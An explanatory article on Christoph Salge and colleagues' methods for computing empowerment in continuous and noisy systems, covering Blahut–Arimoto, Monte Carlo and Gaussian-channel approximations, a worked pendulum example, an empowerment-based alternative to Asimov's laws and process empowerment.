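# Christoph Salge's work on computing empowerment in continuous and noisy environments

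## What does empowerment measure, and why is it expensive to compute?

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent, such as a robot or a simulated animal, can change what it will later sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005, in *Empowerment* and a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They objected that designers of artificial agents have to build and adjust a separate utility function, a score for how good each situation is, for every task. They proposed using one function for all tasks, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, colleagues in Hertfordshire's Adaptive Systems Research Group, later developed faster ways to compute it for systems with continuous variables and noise.

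The intuition behind empowerment is to keep one's options open. Chess players avoid putting a knight on the edge of the board, where it has fewer moves, even when they have no particular move in mind. *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, the main 2013 paper by Salge, Glackin and Polani, uses this example and calls the knight on the edge less empowered. An agent that seeks states with many options needs no goal from its designer. However, it will not seek out a goal state that happens to offer few options, as *Empowerment*, a survey chapter by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), points out.

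### From actions to bits

The definition rests on mutual information, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals, on average, about another. For an action A and a later sensor reading S it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S), the entropy, is the uncertainty about S beforehand, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Suppose A is the position of a light switch, up or down with equal chance, and S is whether the lamp is on. With sound wiring the mutual information is one bit. With a cut wire it is zero.

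Mutual information depends on how often the agent uses each action. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give an example of what the maximisation adds in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses among them uniformly, the outcome is nearly always the same, so the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. The distribution that maximises mutual information puts half the probability on the last action. This gives a capacity of one bit, which is the right value for an agent with two distinct choices.

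Empowerment applies this to sequences of actions. From a starting state r, the n-step empowerment is

E(r) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S | r)

where S is the sensor reading after the last of the n actions. The number n is the horizon. The usual definition treats each sequence as open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes all n actions in advance and does not react to anything it senses on the way. The maximising distribution serves only to calculate the value of the state, and the agent need not behave according to it. Empowerment is zero when every sequence has the same effect, and it can never exceed the logarithm of the number of sequences.

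Klyubin and his colleagues first showed the measure at work in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. The agent can step north, east, south or west or stay where it is, a step into a wall has no effect, and the sensor reports the agent's position. There is no noise, so each sequence has exactly one outcome and H(S | A) vanishes. The best the agent can do is spread its probability evenly over the squares it can reach, and the formula shrinks to

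E(r) = log₂(number of reachable states)

Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares, from which 11 squares are reachable, to 5.52 bits in the most central ones, from which 46 are reachable. A map of these values over all states is called an empowerment landscape.

Empowerment depends on the agent's body and sensors as much as on the maze. In a variant with a box that the agent can push, empowerment is the same everywhere if the agent cannot sense the box. If it can sense the box's position, empowerment is higher near the box, because the agent can then distinguish between paths that end on the same square but leave the box in different places.

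### Noise and long horizons

Once actions have uncertain outcomes, counting reachable states no longer works. Two sequences may lead to overlapping sets of outcomes, and somebody has to find the distribution over sequences that gets the most information through. The standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which information theorists devised in 1972 for channels in general. It starts with equal probability on every sequence and then repeats two steps. For each sequence a it first calculates how far the outcomes of a stand out from the average:

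d(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) log₂( p(s | a) / q(s) )

Here q(s) is the probability of outcome s averaged over all sequences under the current distribution. The algorithm then multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales the results to sum to one. This raises the probability of sequences with distinctive outcomes and lowers that of redundant ones. The average of d(a) under the current distribution is the running estimate of empowerment, and the loop stops when that estimate barely changes.

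Skipping the loop and keeping the equal probabilities saves computation but can underestimate the capacity. Jung and colleagues show this with a toy world of three states, one of them a trap with no exit. From one of the other states, one action leads into the trap and the other avoids it. Over five steps there are 32 action sequences, nearly all of which end in the trap, and weighting them equally gives a mutual information of about 0.2 bits. The capacity stays at one bit, because the agent can still choose between two outcomes. The error grows with the horizon.

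The computation required also grows with n. Blahut–Arimoto requires the outcome distribution of every action sequence, and the number of sequences is the number of actions raised to the power n. With the five actions of the maze, there are 3,125 sequences over 5 steps, 9.8 million over 10 and about 30 billion over 15. In a noise-free maze, one can avoid checking every sequence by searching outward from the starting square and marking each square once, which never involves more than a hundred squares. This shortcut doesn't work with noise. In discrete worlds, one can prune or sample the sequences, but this gives estimates instead of the exact value.

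A short horizon doesn't help much either, because one-step empowerment reflects only the walls directly beside the agent. The middle of a small room with walls two steps away has the same empowerment as an open field. With a very long horizon, such as 100 steps, the agent can reach every square of the maze from any other, so empowerment is the same everywhere, at log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Useful horizons lie in between, and for many systems they are already long enough that enumerating the action sequences takes a lot of computation.

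### What continuous variables add

Even with unlimited computing power, empowerment is hard to apply to continuous quantities such as angles, speeds and motor torques. If a channel copies a real number exactly from action to sensor, its capacity is infinite, because a real number has infinitely many digits and can carry any amount of information. Real systems always have some noise, so their capacity is finite, but a simulated pendulum usually has none. Any two different torque sequences then lead to states that differ in some decimal place. If the agent chooses from a finite list of sequences, every state therefore has the same, maximal empowerment, which is the logarithm of the list's length. The modeller has to add noise to the simulation for empowerment to vary between states.

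Choosing how much noise to assume is a matter of judgement. Jung and colleagues report that with too little noise, all outcomes count as distinct, and with too much, the effects of different actions become hard to tell apart. The right amount depends on the horizon and the length of the time step, and they found it by trial and error for each system. An empowerment value for a continuous system therefore always depends on the assumed noise, whichever method computes it.

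Salge and colleagues wrote in their survey that, even with noise, there was no known analytic solution for the capacity of a general continuous channel. It therefore has to be approximated, and the simplest way is to bin each continuous variable into intervals, treat each interval as one state, and run Blahut–Arimoto on the result.

The survey gives an example of how rounding can distort empowerment. An agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the modeller rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so its empowerment is zero. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so its empowerment is one bit. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference comes from where the modeller put the boundary between bins. The difference would be real if the agent's own sensor rounded this way, since empowerment depends only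 on what the agent can sense, but usually the bins are used only for the calculation.

Finer bins weaken the artefact, but they leave most bins with few samples or none, which inflates the mutual information. In the extreme case, each action lands in its own bin and the landscape is again flat at its maximum. Preventing this takes more samples, and so more computing. For a pendulum, Salge and colleagues used 36 bins for the angle and tried different numbers for the speed. Without speed bins, the landscape was a plain wave that depended only on the angle. It resembled the landscape from a better method only when they used 20 speed bins, which made 720 cells for a system with just two variables. Some estimators of mutual information need no bins, but the leading one requires a fixed joint distribution of actions and outcomes, and Blahut–Arimoto changes that distribution at every iteration.

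### The Monte Carlo method

Jung and colleagues had the better method, which didn't sort outcomes into bins. They assumed that the outcomes of each action sequence follow a Gaussian distribution, with a mean state and a bell-shaped spread along each state variable. In their main experiments, they calculated the mean from the equations of motion and took the spread from the noise they had added. In a further experiment, the agent started without the equations and learned both the mean and the spread from its own experience, using a regression technique called Gaussian processes.

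For a given starting state and N action sequences, the method draws M random samples from each sequence's cloud. It then calculates how probable each sample is under each of the N sequences. A sample that is likely under many sequences gives little information about which one the agent took. An average over the samples replaces the sum over outcomes in d(a), and Blahut–Arimoto runs as before. The actions remain discrete, so a motor with a continuous range of torques has to be represented by a short list of settings.

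Each of the N × M samples needs N evaluations, so a single state requires N² × M probability densities. Jung and his co-authors used 200 samples per sequence. With five actions over three steps, N is 125 and the count is 3.1 million. The method calculates these densities once per state, but every pass of Blahut–Arimoto uses them all again, and the authors allowed up to 150 passes. Because the count grows with the square of N, each further step with five actions multiplies the work by 25. Six steps instead of three would take about 49 billion densities per state.

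They tested the method on three simulated machines that control engineers use as benchmarks. A greedy controller ran each machine, and its only instruction was to pick the action leading to the state with the highest empowerment.

- The inverted pendulum is a pole on a motor too weak to lift it in one go. With 125 sequences the controller swung the pole back and forth, brought it upright and kept it there, in almost the same way as a controller that Jung and his colleagues had optimised for exactly that goal.
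- The bicycle falls over unless the rider leans or steers. Again with 125 sequences, the controller kept it up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions.
- The acrobot is a two-part arm like a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. It needed five steps and 243 sequences, or 11.8 million densities per state, and reached a handstand and held it.

The results are impressive for a controller without a goal, but the acrobot's success is partly due to conventional control theory, which the authors used to derive one of its three actions, a routine for balancing in the handstand position. That routine contributes little to the swing-up because it produces useful output only very near the handstand, but the final balancing depends on it. In the bicycle runs, the bicycle fell from one starting position but did well from its mirror image. The authors traced the fall to sampling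 error, and the bicycle stayed up when they used more samples, which requires more computation.

Salge and colleagues report that computing a full pendulum landscape for more than two steps took days with either binning or the Monte Carlo method, but less than a second with their own Gaussian-channel approximation. The comparison is rough, because the times are for 2012 computers and the approximation does not calculate exactly the same quantity as the other methods, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

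### Why a robot needs the value quickly

A greedy controller needs new empowerment values at every time step, whereas a researcher studying an empowerment landscape can wait days for them. At each step, the controller predicts the state each available action would lead to, calculates the empowerment of all those states and then acts. The pendulum controller in the 2013 paper chooses an action a hundred times per simulated second. With five candidate actions, it needs 500 empowerment values per simulated second. The Monte Carlo method, at its pendulum settings, would have to calculate about 1.6 billion densities to produce them, even before the first pass of Blahut–Arimoto. If an action has several possible successor states, the controller should average over their empowerment, which multiplies the work again. Jung and his colleagues used only the mean successor state in their learning experiment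 because the full average was too unwieldy. According to the survey chapter, all their applications had to run off-line, which rules the method out for robots.

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) say it is generally infeasible to instead calculate the empowerment of every state beforehand and plan a route to the highest. Their paper also extends empowerment from robot control to safety, and is the clearest example of a use that multiplies the computation required.

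Isaac Asimov's fictional laws say that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani argue that no robot of the time could apply rules in ordinary language, since even human lawyers dispute what "harm" covers. They propose three channel capacities in place of the words:

| Quantity | Channel runs from | Channel runs to | Rough counterpart |
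|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | the human's actions | the human's sensors | First Law, protecting the human |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | the human's actions | the robot's sensors | Second Law, responding to the human |
| Robot empowerment | the robot's actions | the robot's sensors | Third Law, preserving itself |

In all three cases the robot chooses its own actions to raise the value. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not harm the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past, so a robot that maximises it would move there without any rule about lasers. The authors present such scenes as proofs of principle and do not offer the three quantities as a complete ethics for robots.

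The greedy controller has to calculate three capacities for each candidate action, which triples the computation. Human empowerment also needs a model that the robot does not get from its own body. The robot has to detect the person and know what that person can do and perceive. Salge and Polani regard this as a hard problem, but separate from the computational one.

Salge and Polani write that computing time grows dramatically with the number of sensor and actuator states and with the horizon. The horizon matters because much of what is bad for people shows only later. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would also resist a restriction that slightly limits someone's freedom now and prevents a large loss next year. Adding up the three quantities leaves open how much weight each should get, and a strict order of priority would in practice make only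 human empowerment count. Salge and Polani suggest that human empowerment over a long enough horizon might produce the other two by itself, since a robot that is broken or out of reach can do little for anyone's future options. They have not tested this, and no exact method could, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

Open-loop sequences also leave out reactions to events along the way. A robot is most useful to a person when it reacts to what the person does, and to value this properly, the calculation would have to include plans that respond to sensor readings. There are far more of these plans. With five actions and five possible readings after the first step, there are 15,625 two-step plans that can react, compared with 25 open-loop sequences.

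Salge and Polani hope that approximations will make empowerment easier to compute. Several existed by 2017, and they expect better ones. For continuous variables, they cite the 2013 Gaussian-channel approximation, which avoids listing action sequences.

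## How does the 2013 Gaussian-channel method work?

The Gaussian-channel approximation describes the effect of every possible action sequence with a single matrix. Communications engineers already had a formula for the capacity of a channel in this form. Salge and colleagues applied it to empowerment in a May 2012 manuscript, which became their 2013 paper. Their survey chapter restates the method as "quasi-linear Gaussian". The earlier Monte Carlo method also assumed Gaussian outcomes, but this method adds the assumption that, near the agent's current state, doubling an action doubles its effect.

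### From the dynamics to a matrix

The method first predicts where the system would end up after n steps if the agent did nothing. It then calculates how far the final sensor readings would shift if the agent changed each action slightly. These sensitivities are derivatives taken at zero action, and they form a matrix T with one row per sensor variable and one column per action. A machine with one motor and two sensor variables has a 2 × 4 matrix over four steps.

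The undisturbed end state shifts every outcome by the same amount, so it reveals nothing about the actions and drops out. What remains is

S = TA + Z

where A is the whole action sequence, written as a list of real numbers, and Z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 on each sensor variable. If the real noise is unequal or correlated, a change of coordinates brings it into this form first.

The method also limits the actions by capping the mean squared size of A at a value P. Without this cap, the agent could space its actions so far apart that noise never blurred two of them together, and the capacity would be infinite. P is called the power limit, a term from radio transmission, but it is not a power in watts.

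### Parallel channels and water-filling

Each action usually affects several sensor variables, which makes the capacity awkward to calculate directly. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, removes the overlap by writing T as

T = UΣVᵀ

U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection), and Σ is zero except for the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal. In the rotated coordinates, each combination of actions affects only one combination of sensor readings, with gain σᵢ. Rotation changes neither the total power nor the noise, which has the same strength in every direction. The problem is now a set of separate parallel channels.

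The capacity of one such channel takes a few lines. Its output is σ times the input plus noise of variance 1. For a given mean squared input P, a Gaussian input makes the output as uncertain as possible, with variance σ²P + 1. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance v is ½ log₂(2πe·v), and subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves ½ log₂(1 + σ²P). Empowerment is the sum over all channels, with the power divided in the best way:

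E(r) = max over P₁ + P₂ + … ≤ P of Σᵢ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ)

The best division follows from diminishing returns. A little more power in channel i raises the capacity in proportion to 1/(1/σᵢ² + Pᵢ), so the strongest channel gets everything until its return has fallen to that of the next. From then on the two share. The usual picture is a vessel with an uneven floor, where the floor under channel i stands at height 1/σᵢ². Pour in an amount P of water, and the depth over each part of the floor is that channel's power:

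Pᵢ = max(ν − 1/σᵢ², 0)

Here ν is the water level that uses up exactly P. Channels whose floor lies above the water get nothing.

Both the manuscript and the survey chapter print σᵢ in the capacity formula where the standard result has σᵢ². The square is needed because σᵢ scales the signal's amplitude, and power is proportional to amplitude squared. Telatar's *Capacity of Multi-antenna Gaussian Channels*, which Salge and his co-authors cite for this step, uses the squared values, as does *On 2×2 MIMO Gaussian Channels with a Small Discrete-Time Peak-Power Constraint* (Dytso, Barletta and Kramer, 2024). The unsquared form also appears in later work on empowerment, including *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020). The calculations below use σᵢ².

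The method needs much less computation than enumerating discrete action sequences. According to the survey chapter, the slowest part is the singular value decomposition, whose size depends on the number of sensor and action variables. Each extra time step adds one column per motor to T, whereas with five discrete actions it multiplies the number of sequences by five. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues call the decomposition straightforward for up to a few hundred dimensions. They calculated pendulum landscapes for 500 successive actions, one per millisecond over half a second.

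### A pendulum worked by hand

The pendulum in the 2013 paper is simple enough to work out by hand. Its state consists of its angle φ from upright and its angular velocity. In each step of length Δt, the angle changes by Δt times the angular velocity, and gravity changes the angular velocity by Δt(g/l) sin φ, where g is the acceleration of gravity and l is the pendulum's length. The action also changes the angular velocity, and the simplest way to measure an action is by that change.

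In this stepwise model, an action affects the velocity first, the angle one step later, and the pull of gravity one step after that. Over one or two steps, T is therefore the same in every state and the landscape is flat. Three steps are the minimum, and for a pendulum at rest at the top or bottom they give

| Effect on | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final angle | 2Δt | Δt | 0 |
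| Final velocity | 1 + Δt²(g/l) cos φ | 1 | 1 |

Only one entry depends on the state. Gravity amplifies an early push at the top, where cos φ is 1, and works against it at the bottom, where cos φ is −1.

With Δt = 0.5 and g/l = 2, the first row of T is (1, 0.5, 0) in both positions, and the second is (1.5, 1, 1) upright and (0.5, 1, 1) hanging. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of TTᵀ, which are 5.25 and 0.25 in the upright position, and 2.87 and 0.63 in the hanging position.

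In the upright position, the strong channel is three pushes in the same direction, in the proportions 4 : 2.5 : 2, which drive the angle and the velocity the same way. The weak channel is a push, a pause and then a push twice as hard the other way, which shifts the angle and the velocity in opposite directions. Pushes in the proportions 1 : −2 : 0.5 cancel out, so there is no third channel.

Water-filling then gives these empowerment values, in bits:

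| Power limit P | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 100 | 5.90 | 6.10 |

A weak agent has more empowerment when the pendulum is upright, and a strong one has slightly more when it is hanging. At low power only the larger singular value matters, because the second channel gets no power until P exceeds 3.8 upright or 1.2 hanging. At high power both channels get nearly equal shares, so the position with more empowerment is the one with the larger product of squared singular values, which is 1.31 upright and 1.81 hanging. The upright pendulum responds more strongly, but its angle and velocity tend to move together. An agent with enough power can set them more independently in the hanging position.

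### The inversion effect

Salge and colleagues found the same reversal and called it inversion. In their four-step landscapes with Δt = 0.7, raising P from 0.1 to 5 produces a new ridge of high empowerment around the lower rest position. With the higher powers, the pendulum stays at the bottom. They attribute this to how power is divided between the two channels, as in the example. The survey chapter interprets it as a strong agent being able to stay where it is and reach everything by force, without having to find a sensitive state as a weak agent does.

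They also noticed that the reversal roughly coincides with the point at which the motor no longer needs to swing the pendulum up, and suspected that it reflects a real change in the system. That is plausible, but the linear model is inaccurate at such powers. In the worked example at P = 0.1, a typical first action turns the upright pendulum by about 7 degrees before the pull of gravity changes with the new angle, and a sine is very nearly a straight line over that range. The turn is about 65 degrees at P = 11, where the ranking flips, and half a circle at P = 100. The values for P = 100 therefore only illustrate the formula and shouldn't be applied to a real pendulum. The crossing point also depends on the missing square, and would fall near P = 5 if the singular values were not squared.

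### The swing-up experiment

The experiment tested whether a greedy controller could use such a landscape. The simulation started with the pendulum hanging at rest. At each step, the controller compared an odd number of evenly spaced actions, from full force one way to full force the other, including zero. It predicted the state the pendulum would reach if it held each action for 50 steps, or half a second, and scored the action by that state's empowerment, calculated from the four-step matrix. It applied the highest-scoring action for one step, then repeated the comparison. Looking only one step ahead also produced a swing-up, but with sharper turns.

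In the successful runs, the pendulum accelerated at full force until it could climb no higher, reversed, and gained height on each swing. It slowed as it approached the top and came to rest there.

Empowerment did not rise steadily on the way. A moving pendulum cannot keep its position, so sometimes every available action led to a state with less empowerment. This helped the controller, because the motion carried the pendulum through low-empowerment states to better ones. In the maze, an agent can stop on any square, so a greedy controller would stay at the first local peak in empowerment. The survey chapter leaves open which kinds of system let a greedy controller reach the state with the highest empowerment.

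The matrix partly explains why this route exists. For a moving pendulum, the cosine uses the angle the pendulum would reach two steps later without any action. In the worked example, a pendulum half a radian short of upright and approaching it at 0.74 radians per second therefore has the same empowerment as one balanced at the top. States like this form ridges that lead to the upright position, and Salge and colleagues say these ridges help the pendulum brake in time.

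Salge and his co-authors varied P and Δt between 0.1 and 1.5. Depending on both values, the pendulum settled upright, kept oscillating or stayed at the bottom. At every power level, at least one time step brought it to the top. Since Δt affects only the empowerment calculation, not the simulated pendulum, the failures at other time steps with the same power came from the empowerment landscape. With a very short Δt, the ridges faded and the landscape became a plain wave in the angle. The controller then pushed the pendulum straight towards the top, and the pendulum could get stuck where gravity balanced the motor, or overshoot and keep circling. With a very long Δt, the linear approximation broke down and the landscape filled with fine ripples. Users have to find a value in between by trial, because the paper gives no rule for choosing one.

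### Estimating the matrix from samples

Many machines have no equations simple enough to differentiate by hand. For these, Salge and colleagues proposed trying action sequences from a given state, recording the results and fitting T by linear regression, which picks the matrix with the smallest squared error. The data could come from a simulator, repeated experiments or an agent's record of what it did in similar situations. Later work trains a neural network to produce the matrix.

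They tested two ways of choosing 625 four-step force sequences, with Δt = 0.7 and P = 0.1. Regular sampling used every combination of five force levels and produced an empowerment landscape close to the one from the equations. Random sampling drew each force from the same range and produced a noisy landscape, with which the pendulum left the bottom but mostly failed to stabilise at the top. They concluded that regular sampling is preferable whenever there is a choice.

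The regression may be more of a problem than the random sampling. The formula in the manuscript has no constant term, so unless the pendulum's undisturbed motion was subtracted first, it would distort the estimate. This distortion cancels exactly on a symmetric grid but not in a random sample, where it could be large because the actions are so small. In that case, adding a constant term would remove most of the noise. This matters for a robot that has to learn from whatever actions it happened to take. A linear fit also needs far fewer than 625 samples, because it estimates only four coefficients and a constant for each sensor variable. The full grid grows fivefold with every added step, so using it would bring back the exponential growth in computation that the method avoids.

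### How much faster it is

The greedy controller ran in real time when the matrix was derived in advance. It was slightly slower with regression, mostly because of the simulated samples. Salge and colleagues gave no controlled timing comparison for the gap between days and less than a second. They argued that a meaningful comparison would be hard to set up because the methods' parameters do not correspond. The Monte Carlo method uses a list of forces of fixed size, while the Gaussian-channel approximation uses P.

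The landscapes were also compared by eye. With suitably chosen parameters, most peaks and troughs coincided, and controllers using the two methods took similar paths to the top. This is reasonable evidence that the fast method preserves the ranking of states for a weak pendulum, which is all a greedy controller uses, but it is not evidence that the two methods give the same values in bits.

### Weak points in the assumptions

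Salge and colleagues derived no error bound. In their survey chapter, they informally assume that the actions stay close enough to zero for the system to look linear, but a user cannot tell from the calculation when this assumption fails. Chung, Shah and colleagues start from the same method in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), and likewise call it reasonable for sufficiently small actions. On a simulated hopping robot, the standard version gave wildly fluctuating values and the robot failed to stabilise. The robot recovered from a fall when they used their own version, which linearises around a planned action sequence instead of around zero. However, they also changed how the controller searches for actions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the linearisation.

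The power limit fits real motors badly because a motor has a hard maximum, whereas a Gaussian distribution gives some probability to actions of any size. In the pendulum experiment, the controller's actions never exceed the square root of the power assigned to a time step, but actions drawn from a Gaussian with that mean square would exceed it about a third of the time. Salge and colleagues acknowledged that they chose this limit because it makes the problem tractable. They would have preferred to restrict each action to a fixed interval, but knew of no method to calculate the capacity directly under that constraint with correlated noise.

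Information theorists still have no general solution for hard limits on the input. For a single channel, Smith proved that the best input is a finite set of values, a result that *Gaussian Identification in MIMO Channels* (2026) recounts. Such a set resembles the short list of motor settings in the Monte Carlo method more than a bell curve. For two inputs and two outputs, Dytso and colleagues describe the capacity as unknown in general, even with a simpler limit on the overall size of the input. They also compared when each kind of limit favours using the stronger channel alone, and found that the conditions nearly match when the limits are small but diverge as they grow. The substitution therefore looks safest for weak agents, for which the linear approximation also works best.

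The 2013 paper tested a single system with two state variables. Tiomkin and colleagues have since used the same linear calculation, with an explicit assumption of weak control, to balance both a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. The double pendulum is a much harder test because it can behave chaotically, but both systems move smoothly.

Contact between objects is a more basic problem. If a robot's hand is just short of a wall, the derivatives at zero action describe free movement, so T does not account for the wall. If the hand would touch the wall even without any action, pushing and pulling produce different responses, and no single matrix describes both. Salge and colleagues called collisions the most critical case for their method because collisions can make the error uncontrollably large.

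## How did Salge and his colleagues handle noise and abrupt changes?

The Gaussian-channel formula assumes independent noise of variance 1 on every sensor variable. Real sensors differ in precision, and a single disturbance, such as a gust of wind, can shift several readings at once. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani show how to account for both in the matrix T, so that the formula still applies.

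Suppose the channel is S = T′A + Z′, where the noise Z′ has covariance matrix K. The diagonal of K holds the noise variance of each sensor variable, and the other entries show how strongly the noise on different variables moves together. Singular value decomposition writes K as UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are directions in which the noise is independent, and Λ holds the variance along each of them. Rotating the readings onto these directions and dividing each by its standard deviation leaves unit noise and a new matrix:

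T = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ T′

Both operations are reversible, so the capacity stays the same. With one channel of gain 1, a power limit of 1 and noise variance 1, empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 1), or 0.50 bits. If the variance rises to 4, the standard deviation is 2, so the rescaled gain is ½ and empowerment falls to ½ log₂(1 + ¼), or 0.16 bits.

Correlated noise can increase an agent's empowerment. If the agent gains a second sensor that its action doesn't affect, and the noise on both sensors has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the second sensor shows most of the noise on the first. The effective squared gain then rises from 1 to 5.3, and empowerment rises from 0.50 to 1.32 bits. If the correlation were perfect, subtracting one reading from the other would give the action without noise. The capacity would be infinite and the rescaling would divide by zero, so the method needs some noise in every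 direction of the sensor space.

### Unpredictable agents

The original Gaussian-channel method used the same noise in every state, so empowerment could fall where actions had less effect but not where their effects became harder to predict. To include this, Salge and colleagues estimate both the matrix and the noise from samples. They simulate many action sequences from a state and calculate the covariances among all the actions and final sensor readings. Writing K_aa for the covariances among actions, K_ss for those among sensor readings, and K_sa and K_as for those between the two, the standard formulas are

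T′ = K_sa K_aa⁻¹

K = K_ss − K_sa K_aa⁻¹ K_as

(The paper prints them with actions and sensors partly swapped.) The first is a linear regression of readings on actions. Covariances are measured from the mean, so the earlier regression's missing constant term is no longer a problem. The second is the variation in the readings that the regression doesn't explain, all of which the method treats as noise.

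Their test world is a flat plane with two round agents, each 30 centimetres across. Once a second, an agent turns by up to 45 degrees and then accelerates at a fixed rate, and agents that collide bounce off each other. The first agent heads north-east, towards the second. The second agent turns at random in one scenario, moves in a straight line that the first agent can predict in another, and is a fixed obstacle in the third. For each starting position, Salge and his colleagues simulated all 625 sequences of four steps, with five possible turns at each step, and ran each sequence ten times. The ten runs differed only in the scenario where the second agent turned at random.

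Empowerment dropped substantially where a collision with the random agent was possible but not certain. It dropped much less with the predictable agent and only slightly with the fixed obstacle, so the drop came mainly from unpredictability, not the collision itself. Where the agents overlapped at the start, empowerment was higher in places, because the bounce gave the first agent extra speed that it could partly steer.

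A greedy controller accordingly kept its distance from the random agent. Only three of its paths from different starting points ended in a collision with that agent, whereas most ended in a collision with the predictable one. Collisions do no damage in this world, and Salge and colleagues note that the controller would avoid all of them if collisions broke the agent's motors. They also concede that a purpose-built algorithm would avoid obstacles better.

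How much noise a second agent adds for the first depends on how well the first agent's own model predicts the second. A person with fixed habits is still a source of noise to a robot that hasn't learned those habits. Over a short horizon, the robot preserves its empowerment by staying away. Approaching the person might improve the robot's model and raise its empowerment later, but the calculation doesn't include that benefit.

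Sampling also partly addresses the collision problem, because samples over the full range of actions include impacts that the derivatives at zero action miss. The straight-line fit then turns the abrupt change into an average slope plus extra noise. This keeps the error from growing out of control, but the noise estimate then includes curvature as well as randomness. In the two predictable scenarios, every action sequence has one outcome, so all the "noise" comes from the poor fit. For example, an agent in open space loses as much forward progress by turning left as by turning right. These effects cancel in the covariance, so the method does not count the agent's control over its forward speed.

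### Averaging over random outcomes

A greedy controller in a noisy world has to score actions that could lead to several states. It can calculate the empowerment of each successor state and average the results, or average the dynamics of those states into one channel and calculate that channel's empowerment. The two results generally differ. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) shows why with an agent that can move in four directions on an infinite grid. If the agent knows its position, its four actions lead to four predictable squares and its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, moving north could lead anywhere, and its empowerment is zero.

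Suppose an action moves the agent to a random square. Averaging empowerment over the successor states gives 2 bits, while averaging the dynamics first gives zero. The second value can never exceed the first, because it leaves out what the agent learns by sensing where it has landed. The first is the right choice for an agent that will know where it has landed before it acts again.

### Process empowerment

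Averaging over successors accounts for the agent observing its state after the first action, but the empowerment of each successor is still computed from fixed, open-loop sequences. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) showed that this can be misleading. In the open centre of its grid world, longer fixed sequences were more likely to get the agent reset. Empowerment measured with fixed sequences was highest in a corridor in the corner, but it was higher in the centre when measured with plans that react to the current state.

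Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, build such reactions into the definition. They keep the final sensor reading as the output of the channel, but replace the fixed action sequence at its input with the whole path of actions and intermediate readings:

E_PR(s₀) = max over π of I(S₁, …, S_T, A₀, …, A_T; S_{T+1} | s₀)

Here π is a set of policies, one for each step, that choose the next action based on everything the agent has done and sensed so far. Without noise, the actions already determine the path, so the value equals ordinary empowerment.

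To find the maximum, the authors extend the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Their version starts with random policies and calculates, for each final reading, how probable each path to it was. It then updates the policy at every step, giving more probability to actions that leave good control over the rest of the path and make the final reading predictable from the path so far. It repeats both operations until the policies settle.

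In their first experiment, a three-step bridge over water connects a narrow strip of land to a large open area. Wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring square, and falling into the water ends all its influence. Ordinary empowerment decreases towards the middle of the bridge because most fixed action sequences end in the water. A greedy agent therefore stays on the small side. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge because a policy can correct for each gust.

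Two further experiments combine empowerment with a ready-made plan for a simpler, noise-free problem. The agent's actions change only its velocity, so it has to steer ahead of time.

- In a hallway, the plan is always to go right, but a horseshoe-shaped obstacle blocks the middle. Without noise, either kind of empowerment guides the agent around it. When the chance of a random move reaches 20% per step, ordinary empowerment no longer does, while process empowerment still works with the same horizon.
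- On a racetrack, the plan drives the agent in a circle but pushes it off the track at certain squares. With 25% noise, ordinary empowerment almost completely fails, and process empowerment mostly keeps the agent on the track.

Salge and his colleagues designed these small worlds to bring out the difference, and they illustrate the results with sample paths instead of success rates. The experiments are good evidence that reacting matters in narrow, dangerous places, but they don't show how often it matters elsewhere.

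Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also counts random events towards the value, because the intermediate readings are part of the input. If a coin toss puts an agent in one of two locked rooms and nothing the agent does has any effect, its ordinary empowerment is zero. But its two-step process empowerment is one bit, because the room it is in after the first step predicts the room after the second. Some of the gap between the two measures in noisy worlds may therefore be due to chance rather than control. A purer version would count only what the actions contribute, but the researchers don't yet have an algorithm for it.

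Process empowerment is also harder to compute than ordinary empowerment, because its policies depend on the history and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Updating the steps in parallel reduces the computing time but doesn't remove this growth. So far the method covers only discrete worlds, though the authors expect a continuous version to be much faster.

### Sampling in block worlds

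A linear approximation makes no sense in some worlds. For example, removing a block either opens a passage or doesn't. Researchers at Hertfordshire therefore also looked for ways to examine fewer discrete sequences.

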